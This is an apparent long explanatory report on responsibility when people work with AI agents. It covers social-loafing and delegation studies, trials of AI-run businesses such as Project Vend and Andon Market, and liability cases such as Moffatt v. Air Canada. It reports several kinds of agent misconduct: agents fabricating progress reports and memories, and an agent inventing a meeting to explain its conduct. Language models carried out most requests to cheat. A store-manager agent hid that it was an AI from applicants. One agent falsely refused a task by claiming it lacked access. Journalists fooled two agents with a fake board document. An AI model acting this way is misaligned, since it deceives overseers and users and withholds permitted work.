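People blame machines, even though nobody can punish them. Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?* describes research in which people held an AI driving assistant partly responsible for successes and failures, even while calling it a mere tool. Meier, Wylie and Laham found in *Who's to Blame?* that blaming one party reduced the blame people placed on the other, whether each was a human or a machine. Working with an agent could therefore reduce the blame a person receives.

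People are more likely to loaf when their partner does the job well, when both do the same work, and when nobody can tell who contributed what. According to *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, a study of double checks by two people, earlier research found no loafing when the partner was moderately reliable, and a poor partner can make people work harder. By this logic, people are more likely to loaf as agents improve. An agent's records could reduce loafing by showing what each person did, but only if somebody reads them.

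The "sense of agency" is the feeling of being the author of one's actions and their effects. Researchers disagree about whether acting with a partner weakens this feeling only if the partner seems to have intentions. *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* cites evidence that it weakens when people act alongside another person, perhaps because they imagine what the other might do, but not when they act alongside something without intentions. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* cites an experiment in which a robot weakened it too. If apparent intentions do matter, a persona that makes an AI agent seem purposeful could weaken people's sense of agency further.

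### Inspecting boards after a robot

In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) looked for social loafing in 42 students who searched 320 pictures of circuit boards for scratches, cracked parts and bad soldering. The pictures were blurred except for a small square that the students moved with a mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board a student looked at and for how long.

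Some students checked boards alone. The others checked them after Panda, a robot arm introduced as their team partner, had supposedly inspected them and marked the defects in red. (The robot only moved as if it were taking pictures, and the researchers had prepared the marks.) Panda's marks were perfect for the first three-quarters of the session but missed five defects in the last quarter. Students working alone found 4.2 of these five on average, while those working with Panda found 3.3.

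In the first three-quarters of the session, the two groups searched about as much of each board, for about as long. They also reported similar levels of effort and responsibility, although students with a robot partner had poorer detection. Cymek and colleagues suggest that these students kept moving the square but paid less attention to what it revealed.

Other factors could explain the poorer detection. By the last quarter, students working alone had practised on 72 unmarked defects, while those working with Panda had never seen one. People who have no reason to expect a defect may overlook it, however responsible they feel. The students also signed up for either a "human–robot collaboration" study or a "visual inspection" study, so the groups may have differed from the start. The statistical evidence is also weak. The reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, and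 a two-sided test would give a value slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The experiment also does not show that calling Panda a partner mattered, since no group received the same marks from something described as a tool. Cymek and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which people worked with a robot partner to fill gift bags. It found no loss of performance, but these people tended to report less effort than those who worked alone or with a human.

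### Letting a machine do the lying

Sharing a task can also make it easier to behave badly. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a standard test of honesty. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported. Everybody saw the same rolls, which were worth 35 cents if reported honestly and 60 cents if reported as all sixes.

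In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a simple program to do it in one of three ways.

| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Entered each number | 95% |
| A program following rules | Chose which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A program trained on examples | Picked an honest, partly honest or dishonest set of examples | About 50% |
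| A program with a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second study, in which people could choose whether to use the program, had almost the same results among those who used it.

Köbis and colleagues argue that many people would like the extra money but don't want to see themselves as cheats. Someone who writes a rule has to state that a one should become a six, while someone who turns a dial towards profit leaves the program to work out which numbers to change. The vaguer the instruction, the easier it is to avoid thinking of the result as one's own lie. Honesty also fell when people wrote explicit rules, which the researchers hadn't expected. Perhaps writing a rule once feels less dishonest than entering false numbers ten times.

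The 15% figure probably overstates the dial's effect. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people who chose at random would have looked honest about 14% of the time. The main results held when the researchers measured the size of the reported rolls instead, but random settings would have raised the reported rolls too. The drop to 50% with training examples is harder to dismiss, even though one in three random choices there would have been honest.

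Most people instruct today's agents in ordinary language. Köbis and colleagues tested this separately by asking 390 people to write instructions for both a human and a machine that would report the rolls. By the participants' own description, about 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no significant difference between those for humans and those for machines. In a similar experiment about tax, people meant machines to declare 82.9% of their income and humans to declare 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference. The vagueness of the instructions therefore seems to matter more than whether a machine receives them, although nobody tested how people would use a dial to instruct a human.

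The larger difference was in how often recipients complied. Human recipients carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, although obeying would have earned them money. The language models carried out roughly 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die-roll task. Those models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now several generations old, and current ones may behave differently. But the results suggest that when a team replaces a person with an agent, it can lose the safeguard of someone who might refuse. If Dana wants to delay paying suppliers, she could tell Morgan to "improve our cash position" and not ask how. A human clerk in Morgan's place might object to delaying payment by inventing a query on every invoice.

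These experiments measured honesty rather than how responsible people felt. Köbis and colleagues also asked participants about their moral emotions but found no clear pattern, so their explanation remains an inference from behaviour. However, *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that delegation made people less selfish in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss.

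### Taking more of the blame

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from four experiments with 1,801 people in total, reported in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026). Participants read about a two-member team that approved bank loans. The second member was either a colleague or an "Artificial Intelligence system". An audit then found the team responsible for a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, but participants weren't told which member had caused it. They divided 100 points of responsibility between the two.

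In the first study, people paired with the AI gave themselves 47.8 points, and people paired with a colleague gave themselves 40.8. In some of the later studies, participants judged another employee instead of imagining themselves in the team.

| Study | Whose share | With an AI partner | With a human partner | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: discrimination | One's own | 47.8 | 40.8 | 0.24 |
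| 2: falsified finances | Another employee's | 64.6 | 51.4 | 0.71 |
| 2: filing error | Another employee's | 65.0 | 53.8 | 0.60 |
| 3: irresponsible lending | One's own | 58.9 | 48.5 | 0.52 |
| 4: discrimination | One's own | 55.6 | 45.3 | 0.46 |
| 4: discrimination | Another employee's | 64.1 | 55.1 | 0.40 |

The pattern is consistent and appears for both serious and minor mistakes. It also goes against people's tendency to protect themselves from blame. In every study that asked people how much of the blame was theirs, those paired with a colleague took less than half.

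Nyilasy and colleagues argue that people see an AI as less free to choose, and so assign more of the responsibility to the human. In the second study, participants rated which team member had more freedom to make decisions. The human employee scored about 71 out of 100 when the partner was an AI and 53 when it was another person. Statistically, these ratings accounted for about 5.3 points of the 12.2-point difference in responsibility. However, participants gave these ratings after assigning responsibility, so some participants may have been justifying their earlier answer.

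The third and fourth studies tested two other explanations. People paired with an AI did not feel a significantly greater threat to their self-worth, so they probably weren't accepting blame to prove their value. They rated the AI as having less of a mind than a colleague, but this rating didn't predict how they divided the blame.

### A larger share of what?

A slider that divides 100 points can measure only each party's share of responsibility, so it can miss a drop in how responsible someone feels. Suppose Tom rates his own responsibility for a mistake at 4 out of 10 and a colleague's at 6, which gives him a 40% share. With an AI partner, he might rate himself at 3 and the AI at 3. His share would rise to 50% even though he felt less responsible. Separate ratings for each party would have revealed such a drop, but Nyilasy and colleagues didn't collect them.

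The later studies may also have found larger effects because they asked different questions. The first study, which found the smallest difference, asked only who was more responsible for the outcome. The others averaged the answers to three questions, and in the second study one of these asked who should take most of the punishment. People may choose the human for that question because punishing software makes little sense.

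People also varied widely in how much blame they took. In the first study, the standard deviation of people's own shares was 33 points with an AI partner and 24 with a colleague. Some people evidently took nearly all the blame when working with an AI, while others took very little. A manager therefore can't predict from the average alone how much blame a particular employee will take.

People can also give an AI most of the responsibility but still less than they would give a colleague. In the first study, the AI received about 52 points, compared with 59 for a human partner. This distinction may explain the seemingly opposite finding of Brailsford, Vetere and Velloso (2025), whose 321 participants tended to hold AI systems more responsible than people for the outcomes of shared decisions.

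Finally, the participants only imagined the bank and hadn't approved a real loan, so admitting fault had no consequences for them. An employee who could lose a bonus might be less willing to admit it.

### Which results can hold together?

Most of the apparent conflict disappears when the comparisons are set side by side, including the one with ALEX-3, the AI employee in Wiles and colleagues' experiment.

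| Experiment | Compared with | What the researchers measured | Result with the AI or robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cymek and colleagues | Working alone | Defects found | Fewer |
| Cymek and colleagues | Working alone | Stated responsibility | No clear difference |
| Köbis and colleagues | Reporting the rolls oneself | Honesty | Lower |
| Köbis and colleagues | Instructing a person | Requests to cheat on the die rolls | No clear difference |
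| Nyilasy and colleagues | A human partner | Share of blame after a mistake | Larger for the human |
| Wiles and colleagues | An AI tool | Share of responsibility for documents | Smaller for the manager, but only where firms list agents on a chart |

Working with an AI partner can make someone feel less responsible, even if working with a human partner would reduce that feeling more. Nyilasy and colleagues had no group that worked alone, but suppose someone working alone would accept 90 of the 100 points. Based on the figures from their first study, that would fall to about 48 with an AI partner, a drop of 42 points, and to about 41 with a human partner, a drop of 49.

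The shift towards ALEX-3 fits the same order. If people assign responsibility according to how freely each party can act, an AI employee should receive more than a tool and less than a person. A job title and a place on the organisation chart may make software seem freer to decide, even if its abilities haven't changed. This explanation is a conjecture, since neither experiment varied only the AI's freedom. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest their effect might reverse if an AI had broad authority and its human partner had to follow strict procedures.

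Timing also helps explain why the results differ. The circuit-board and die-roll experiments measured what people did before anyone had discovered a problem, while the loan experiments measured how people assigned blame afterwards. Dana could skim Morgan's packets for months because they are usually right, then sincerely accept most of the blame when a payment goes wrong, even though her willingness to accept it would not have helped her catch the error.

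A direct test of how sharing work affects both care and blame would randomly assign people to do the same checking job alone, with an unnamed tool, with an AI teammate or with a human colleague. Researchers would plant errors and count how many each person caught. They would also ask people to rate their own responsibility and any partner's on separate scales, once before the errors were revealed and once after.

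## What happens when most of the team is AI?

In trials where AI agents held most of the jobs, they built a working app, found suppliers and hired staff, but they forgot their own decisions and reported work that nobody had done. Newer models and better tools have reduced some of the business mistakes, but agents were still forgetting decisions and making false reports in 2026. The trials are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does, because none had a comparison team of people and most come from companies or journalists who benefit from a good story.

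| Trial | AI model | Jobs held by AI | People's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany, a simulated firm (2024–25) | Twelve models, of which Gemini 2.5 Pro did best | One worker on trial and all its colleagues | None during a task |
| HurumoAI, a start-up (from June 2025) | Several, mostly recent versions of Claude | Five, including chief executive and head of HR | One founder and, briefly, an intern |
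| Project Vend, first phase (2025) | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Shopkeeper | Customers and people who restocked the shelves |
| Project Vend, second phase (2025) | Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 | Shopkeeper, chief executive and merchandise maker | The same |
| Andon Market, a shop (from April 2026) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Store manager | Shop workers and outside overseers |
| Andon Café (from April 2026) | Gemini | Café manager | Baristas |

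### A firm made of software

Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, built a simulated software firm to measure how well agents do office work. An agent received one of 175 tasks and could use a browser, a code editor and the firm's chat service. Claude 3.5 Sonnet played the agent's colleagues, each of whom had a name, a role and responsibilities. In one finance task, for example, the agent had to work out that it should ask the finance director, David Wong.

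Each task had several checkpoints worth points. Programs usually checked them by looking at the firm's files, websites and chats, so an agent couldn't pass just by saying it had finished. Half of a task's score was awarded in proportion to the points earned, and the other half only if the agent passed every checkpoint. An agent with three of four points therefore scored 37.5%.

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks and had an average score of 39.3%, which implies that it earned about a quarter of the points on the tasks it didn't complete. Most models did badly on tasks that involved the chat service. In one, an agent asked a colleague, Alex, whom to meet next. Alex recommended Chen Xinyi, but the agent declared the task finished without contacting her. Another agent couldn't find the person it needed to question, so it gave another user that person's name.

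Splitting the work among agents didn't help. A single agent using GPT-4o completed 8.6% of the tasks, while a multi-agent system using the same model completed 4.0%. In the multi-agent system, a lead agent handed web browsing to another agent, which often ran out of steps and then failed to resume where it had stopped. The two systems differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of delegation alone.

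These models are now several generations old, and Xu and colleagues had no scores for people doing the same tasks, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. But in later trials, where no program was checking their work, agents also left exchanges with colleagues unfinished and claimed successes they had not achieved.

### The start-up that either sat still or kept talking

The journalist Evan Ratliff founded HurumoAI in the summer of 2025 for his podcast, *Shell Game*. He wanted to see whether AI agents could run a company, as some AI firms promised. He described the set-up in *What happens when your co-workers are AIs?* (2026), a Clearer Thinking podcast interview. Ratliff and Maty Bohacek, a Stanford student who researches AI, built the agents on a commercial platform called Lindy. Each agent had its own voice and memory and could use email, phone and Slack. Ratliff changed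 models often, but by early 2026 he mostly used the latest Claude models for conversation and cheaper ones for jobs such as sorting email.

Ratliff gave each agent only a basic role. Kyle Law, the chief executive, started as a "startup guy" with no past. When Ratliff asked for background, Kyle claimed to have studied at Stanford and worked at two earlier startups. The software saved this conversation in a document called Kyle's memory, which Kyle consulted before later conversations. Kyle then repeated the story, and the software saved each repetition too. The document eventually ran to about 300 pages.

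Ratliff had hoped the agents might build the company by themselves within days, but they did nothing until something triggered them, such as an email or a calendar alert. Once they started talking, they triggered each other. One would mention a weekend hike, another would praise the trail, and the conversation could go on for hours until the account ran out of credits. If all five agents answer every message, one remark gets four replies, and each of those gets four more. Ratliff later told the agents to speak only once or twice in any conversation, which would limit a conversation among all five to about ten messages.

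The false progress reports were harder to prevent. Agents phoned Ratliff, sometimes unprompted, to describe work they had never done. One falsely reported that the company had tested its product and had 200 users. In Scientific American's *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up*, Ratliff estimated that about 10% of what the agents said was made up. This was an impression rather than a count, and Ratliff had no regular method for finding the false statements.

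The agents wrote all the code for Sloth Surf, an app that watches videos or browses the web for people tempted to procrastinate, then emails them a summary. Thousands of people have used it. Kyle could find hundreds of investors, collect their addresses and send each a tailored email in about 15 minutes, although some addresses were wrong and nobody had invested by the time of the interviews. The agents did worse at jobs that needed judgement. When members of the public suggested new features, the agents tended to start building them without asking whether they were worthwhile, and Ratliff spent more time managing this work than doing it himself would have taken.

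The personas may have contributed to the false reports. A chief executive is expected to have a career, a weekend and some progress to report, and a language model playing one can invent all three. This is only a hypothesis, since HurumoAI had no unnamed agents for comparison. Ratliff also warned that small changes to an agent's instructions can change its behaviour a lot, so outsiders who can't read the instructions can't tell how much of an experiment is "a stage play". A podcast raises the same doubt, since mishaps make better episodes than work that goes smoothly.

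### A shopkeeper in a blue blazer

Ratliff aimed that warning partly at Anthropic, which had also put its model in charge of a business. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Staff called the agent Claudius. According to the part of its instructions that Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, it owned a vending machine, had to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

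Claudius found unusual products quickly and refused requests for harmful ones, but it lost money. It turned down $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid, because it quoted prices without looking up the cost. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its 25% staff discount, Claudius agreed to stop offering discount codes but was offering them again within days.

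On 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs. An Andon Labs employee replied that no Sarah worked there, and Claudius threatened to find another supplier. It also claimed to have signed a contract in person at the address of the cartoon family in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, it tried to send a series of emails to Anthropic's security team.

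Claudius then noticed that the date was April Fool's Day. Its notes recorded a meeting, which never happened, where security staff told it that somebody had modified it to believe it was human as a joke. Claudius gave employees this explanation and went back to work. Anthropic doesn't know what set off the episode. Anyone who relied on the notes alone would have found a plausible but entirely false account of it.

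### What a manager agent fixed

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the company upgraded the model and gave Claudius better tools, including customer records and a display of what each item had cost. It also added two agents. Clothius designed and sold merchandise, and Seymour Cash, the chief executive, set sales targets and ruled on Claudius's requests to treat customers generously.

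After Seymour arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these cost the shop the full price, while discounts cost it only part. Seymour refused more than 100 requests for leniency but approved about eight times as many. Some mornings, staff found that the two agents had spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence", much as Ratliff's agents had talked about hiking. Stricter instructions eventually stopped this.

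The shop did start to make money, and loss-making weeks became rare. Anthropic suspects this happened despite Seymour, which ran on the same model as Claudius and so shared many of its blind spots. It credits a simpler change, requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times before answering a request. Clothius also helped, perhaps because its job was clearly separate. Schneier on Security's *AI & Humans* (2026) draws a similar lesson from another Anthropic product, in which dividing tasks well could matter more than having the most expensive model. Project Vend can't separate these causes, because Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the staffing over the same months, and its employees had also grown tired of pestering Claudius for deals.

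People still caught the worst mistakes. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee told them that a US law from 1958 bans such deals. Claudius tried to hire an employee as a security guard at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage, and it had no authority to hire anyone. During a vote on what to call the chief executive, somebody convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted the same way. Claudius then announced that an employee named Mihir had been elected chief executive.

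Journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* then tested the shop in their own newsroom. According to a passage from the newspaper quoted on Hacker News, they produced a fake document in which the company's board suspended Seymour's powers and all profit-making sales. Claudius passed it on, the two agents discussed it, Seymour accepted it, and everything in the machine became free. A second agent is meant to catch what the first one misses, but Seymour's only information about the board came from Claudius.

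### When the AI manages people

Ratliff also tried having the agents manage a person. HurumoAI hired an intern, Julia, after an AI video avatar interviewed the candidates, who all knew that the company's staff were AI agents. According to Ratliff, the agents would ask her for something one day and forget the request by the next, so they couldn't check whether she had done it or how well.

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop managed by an AI agent called Luna. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna received $100,000, a company card and an instruction to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and interviewed applicants by phone, offering some of them work after one call of 5 to 15 minutes. Sometimes it told them it was an AI only if they asked, because it expected that disclosing this would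 put good candidates off. Andon Labs is the workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay (Fortune, 2026).

In August, Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The conversation logs show that Luna was forgetful rather than ruthless, although headlines presented the case as an AI firing a human. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. It gave the worker warnings and extra training, but recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs eventually told it to look up its own rules and consider whether the worker was still suitable. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, said that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

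Accounts of Luna's independence differ. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, claims that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input. The Next Web counters that every important decision so far has followed a prompt from a person. Both may be roughly right if most of the daily decisions are about routine orders and schedules. But Luna needed a reminder before it handled a months-old problem, so it isn't yet doing the part of a manager's job that takes initiative.

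Other lapses affected staff directly. Luna lost the rota the day after the shop opened and emailed everybody asking if someone could come in. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, records that Luna monitored employees and gave false accounts of what it had done. According to ynet's *לראשונה* (2026), an Israeli news report, other workers called working under an AI agent nauseating. These are brief second-hand accounts, and a shop with a handful of employees can't show how most people would react.

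A visit by two doctors in June points to a different weakness, which is that nobody in the shop could take payment while Luna was offline. Customers pay by talking to Luna on a telephone, and staff hadn't been given permission to accept cash or cards. The doctors exchanged emails for about two weeks to buy two mugs, which arrived broken. An absent human manager would normally leave somebody else in charge.

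Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in the same month as the shop, with an agent called Mona as manager. Euronews (2026) reports that Mona applied for the permits, advertised the jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and chose the baristas. Mona was much worse at buying supplies. Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. Mona then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, until the baristas warned that they would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kg of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf where customers could see them. PC Gamer adds that Mona often messaged staff outside working hours and sometimes forgot to order bread, which left the café without sandwiches.

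By early May, the café had made more than $5,700 in sales but had less than $5,000 left of its original budget of about $21,000, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026). Many new cafés spend heavily before they earn much, so three weeks of figures are weak evidence of Mona's ability. The shop has a longer record, but it had still made no profit by August. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a local journalist's report that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing Andon Labs.

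### Which failures have shrunk?

Agents have become better at carrying out a long series of ordinary business steps. In TheAgentCompany, one agent gave up after asking a colleague one question. By 2026, Luna and Mona could advertise a job, interview the applicants and choose between them. Project Vend's agents began pricing goods above cost once they could see the cost and had to check it. No account of Luna or Mona describes anything like the blazer episode, but a few months with two agents is too little evidence to show that such episodes have ended.

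Forgetting has changed less. Claudius brought back its discounts within days, Ratliff's agents forgot what they had asked an intern to do, and Luna forgot its own policy. A better model alone may not fix this, since the surrounding software supplies the memory. Ratliff couldn't tell whether Kyle read its 300 pages from the top or the bottom. The agents' eagerness to please also persisted, at least through the second phase of Project Vend. Luna's months of patience with the late worker may be another example.

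The comparison is rough because more can go wrong when running a café than a fridge, and each trial used different tools. All of these models are also much less capable than the best ones available at the end of 2026. A cleaner test would put successive models in charge of the same shop, with the same tools and the same customers trying to trick them.

### How a false report becomes a record

Kyle's invented Stanford degree shows the simplest way for a false report to spread. The model makes up a detail, the software saves it, and the model later reads it as fact. The document doesn't distinguish what happened from what Kyle said had happened. Outsiders could exploit this. Ratliff found that if people wrote to Kyle as old friends and mentioned a trip they had supposedly taken together, Kyle would claim to remember it, and the trip would enter its memory too.

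An agent's error can become harder to trace when a second agent relies on it. Suppose Dana's finance team has three agents, and one of them, Morgan, writes in its weekly summary that a supplier has confirmed a price increase, although no letter came. The forecasting agent reads the summary and includes the higher price in its forecast, which the budget agent cites. When Dana asks a month later whether the supplier confirmed the price, Morgan searches the shared files and finds three documents that look like separate sources but all depend on the line it invented.

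Summaries make this worse because they tend to drop words that signal uncertainty. "The supplier has probably agreed, letter to follow" becomes "supplier agreed". They also combine many claims. If one statement in ten is false, as Ratliff estimated, and the errors are unrelated, a summary of five statements has a 59% chance of being entirely true (0.9⁵), and a summary of ten has a 35% chance.

The trials provide only partial evidence for such chains. In HurumoAI and the first phase of Project Vend, agents stored claims they had invented, and in the case of the fake board document, a falsehood passed from one agent to another. Nobody has published a count of how often an invented claim passes through three or four agents, or how often one of them catches it.

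Agents can also spread false claims about what they cannot do. Every, a media and software company, gave its employees AI assistants in Slack and found that the assistants often said they had no access to email or other apps that were connected. SaaStr, which runs events for software companies, asked its event agent to invite every investor and chief executive to a brunch. The agent refused, saying it could see only 17 of them and needed a spreadsheet, though it had access to all the data and had used it an hour earlier. If another agent had recorded that answer, the company might have planned the brunch for only 17 people.

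The most promising remedy is to require agents to link each claim to a record they can't write themselves. A report of 200 users should link to the list of accounts, and Morgan's note about a price should link to the supplier's letter. TheAgentCompany's scoring worked in much this way, and so did the rule that made Claudius look up prices. Physical goods provide a similar check because people can see them. Mona's baristas couldn't miss 120 eggs, but there is no physical sign that a reported user test never took place.

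### More agents, fewer people who might notice

Each new agent adds work for its supervisor, beyond the fatigue of reading more output. SaaStr, which uses about 20 agents, reported that it could add only about one agent a month without quality suffering, and that the executive in charge spent 20% of her time managing them. Each agent needed 30 days of initial training and then daily maintenance.

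The number of possible pairs of agents grows faster than the number of agents. Five agents can form 10 pairs, and 20 can form 190. Most pairs may never exchange a message, but a supervisor tracing a false claim may have to search any of them. The agents also work at night, as Anthropic's staff learned from nearly 13 hours of celebratory messages in the shop's Slack channel.

A good AI supervisor might catch a missed deadline or a price below cost. Seymour's record suggests that the supervisor needs different information from what the agents it oversees have, and preferably a different model. Y Combinator's *Andon Labs*, a start-up investor's profile of the company, includes the line "Safety from humans in the loop is a mirage". Yet it was people at Andon Labs who noticed that Luna had let the lateness continue.

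Replacing people with agents also removes colleagues who might have spoken up. Suppose each person in a team of six has a 20% chance of noticing that a colleague's report is invented. At least one of the other five would notice 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). If agents replace everyone except the manager and accept what they read in each other's notes, the chance falls to 20%. The manager would also have more reports to read, and would probably still have to answer for the false one.

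## Who answers when an AI teammate causes harm?

The company that uses an AI agent will usually have to answer for harm the agent causes, because the agent has no money to pay with and no job to lose. A Canadian tribunal has rejected an airline's attempt to avoid responsibility for its chatbot, and California has banned the defence that an AI system caused harm on its own. Neither the ruling nor the ban settles who inside the company should take the blame. European rules will require trained human overseers for some workplace AI from December 2027, but not for an agent that only processes invoices.

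### Cause, cost and explanation

Suppose the supplier's letter in the invoice example was about a different motor, and the manufacturer overpaid by €480. People who ask who is responsible may want to know who caused the overpayment. In this case, Tom sent the wrong letter, Morgan misread it and Dana signed. They may instead want to know who must cover the loss or face discipline. Or they may want someone to explain to the auditor what happened and what will change.

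Morgan is only part of the cause, because somebody chose the model, wrote its instructions and gave it access to the payment queue. Morgan can't bear the €480 loss, because an AI agent has no legal personality, which is the capacity to own property, make contracts and take part in a lawsuit. Dana can rewrite Morgan's instructions or switch it off, which may prevent a repeat but doesn't recover the money.

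Morgan could easily produce an explanation, but it might not be true. Claudius, the agent in Anthropic's office shop, explained its odd behaviour by citing a meeting that never took place. Even if Morgan's explanation were accurate, a person would still have to promise that things would change and take responsibility if they didn't.

A legislature could give AI agents legal personality, as companies already have. But there would be little point in suing an agent without assets, and its legal status might protect the firm behind it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of the state's ban while it was still a bill, quotes a law review article in which Michael Duffy warns against ideas that could let those who profit from AI avoid liability for its consequences.

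### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines will cause some harm for which nobody meets the conditions for blame. People normally hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if that person could foresee and control its behaviour. The maker of a learning machine can't foresee everything it will do, and its operator can't fully control it.

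AI agents seem to fit this description. Dana didn't train the model and can't trace why it misread a letter, and the company that trained it has never seen the letter.

But the argument requires a lot of foresight. In the earlier example, Dana can't predict which invoice Morgan will get wrong, but she could learn that it makes mistakes on about three in ten invoices with changed prices. If she lets it pay these unchecked, she is taking a known risk. Employers likewise answer for staff mistakes they couldn't have predicted individually.

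An agent can still cause harm for which nobody is to blame, if everyone took reasonable care and had no reason to expect that kind of harm. Even then, the law could make a company compensate the victim without finding anyone at fault.

### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on a person who had little control. Madeleine Clare Elish called this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article on accidents involving automated systems. The nearest human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

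One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew stalled the aircraft. The pilots had little practice at flying by hand at that height because the autopilot usually did it, and they had to take over at a very difficult moment. Many accounts still dwelt on the pilots' errors.

A company can create both problems with the same mistake. It might tell a customer that nobody could have predicted what the agent did, then discipline the employee who approved it.

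Whether Dana deserves the blame depends partly on how much time she had. Suppose Morgan handles 100 invoices a week and makes 4.8 mistakes on average, at the rates given earlier. The company gives Dana two hours to check them, which is enough for 20. If she checks all ten with changed prices and ten others, she catches about 3.2 mistakes and misses about 1.6. Whoever decided that two hours was enough is responsible for those 1.6. If she spends the two hours on routine invoices instead, knowing that changed prices are riskier, some of the blame is hers.

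### Gaps that organisations make

Many accountability gaps have more to do with management than with technology. In *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, Spinellis (2026) argues that managers remain accountable for work they delegate, including work they delegate to AI agents. His example is Barings, a 230-year-old bank that collapsed in 1995. The trader Nick Leeson controlled both his own trading and the office that processed it, and ambiguous reporting lines left nobody clearly responsible for supervising him. The inquiry into the collapse found that management had failed to understand the work, separate duties, set up controls or act on warnings.

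By this reasoning, a company that leaves an agent unsupervised has created the gap itself. The company can close it by deciding who sets the agent's tasks, who checks the results and who can stop the agent. This answers much of Matthias's argument, because Dana doesn't need to see inside the model if she can test its work, limit its payments and reverse its mistakes. Spinellis would not give agents final responsibility for irreversible payments, or for important work that nobody in the organisation can assess.

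Vague supervision is even riskier with an agent than with a trader like Leeson at Barings. Leeson went to prison, and the prospect of prison may restrain other traders, but it can't restrain an agent. Spinellis also notes that an agent is less likely than a conscientious employee to object to an absurd instruction, and can turn a small misunderstanding into thousands of errors.

If the company writes Dana's name next to Morgan's and changes nothing else, assigning roles can also create a moral crumple zone, where a person takes the blame for a failure they had little control over. Giving software job titles widens the accountability wedge.

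### An airline and its chatbot

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought a flight the same day, applied within a week and got no refund.

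*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) went to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body in British Columbia. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated it as a case of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed customers a duty of care, that its information was misleading, that it had been careless, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the information and lost money as a result.

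The airline argued, without explaining why, that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers wrote that this in effect treated the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A BBC article quoted by the California committee attributes these words to the airline, but they are Rivers's summary of its argument.

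Rivers called the argument "a remarkable submission". He replied that the chatbot was just a part of the website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there. The airline also said Moffatt could have found the right information on the linked page, but Rivers saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the site was more trustworthy than another.

He ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees. (Two slips in his addition seem to have cost Moffatt C$20.)

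The decision is famous, but its legal weight is limited. Small-claims rulings don't bind other courts, and the airline offered little evidence, not even the contract terms it relied on. It also didn't tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have used a language model. Rivers found that the airline had been careless, whereas a company that had tested its agent thoroughly could argue that it had taken reasonable care.

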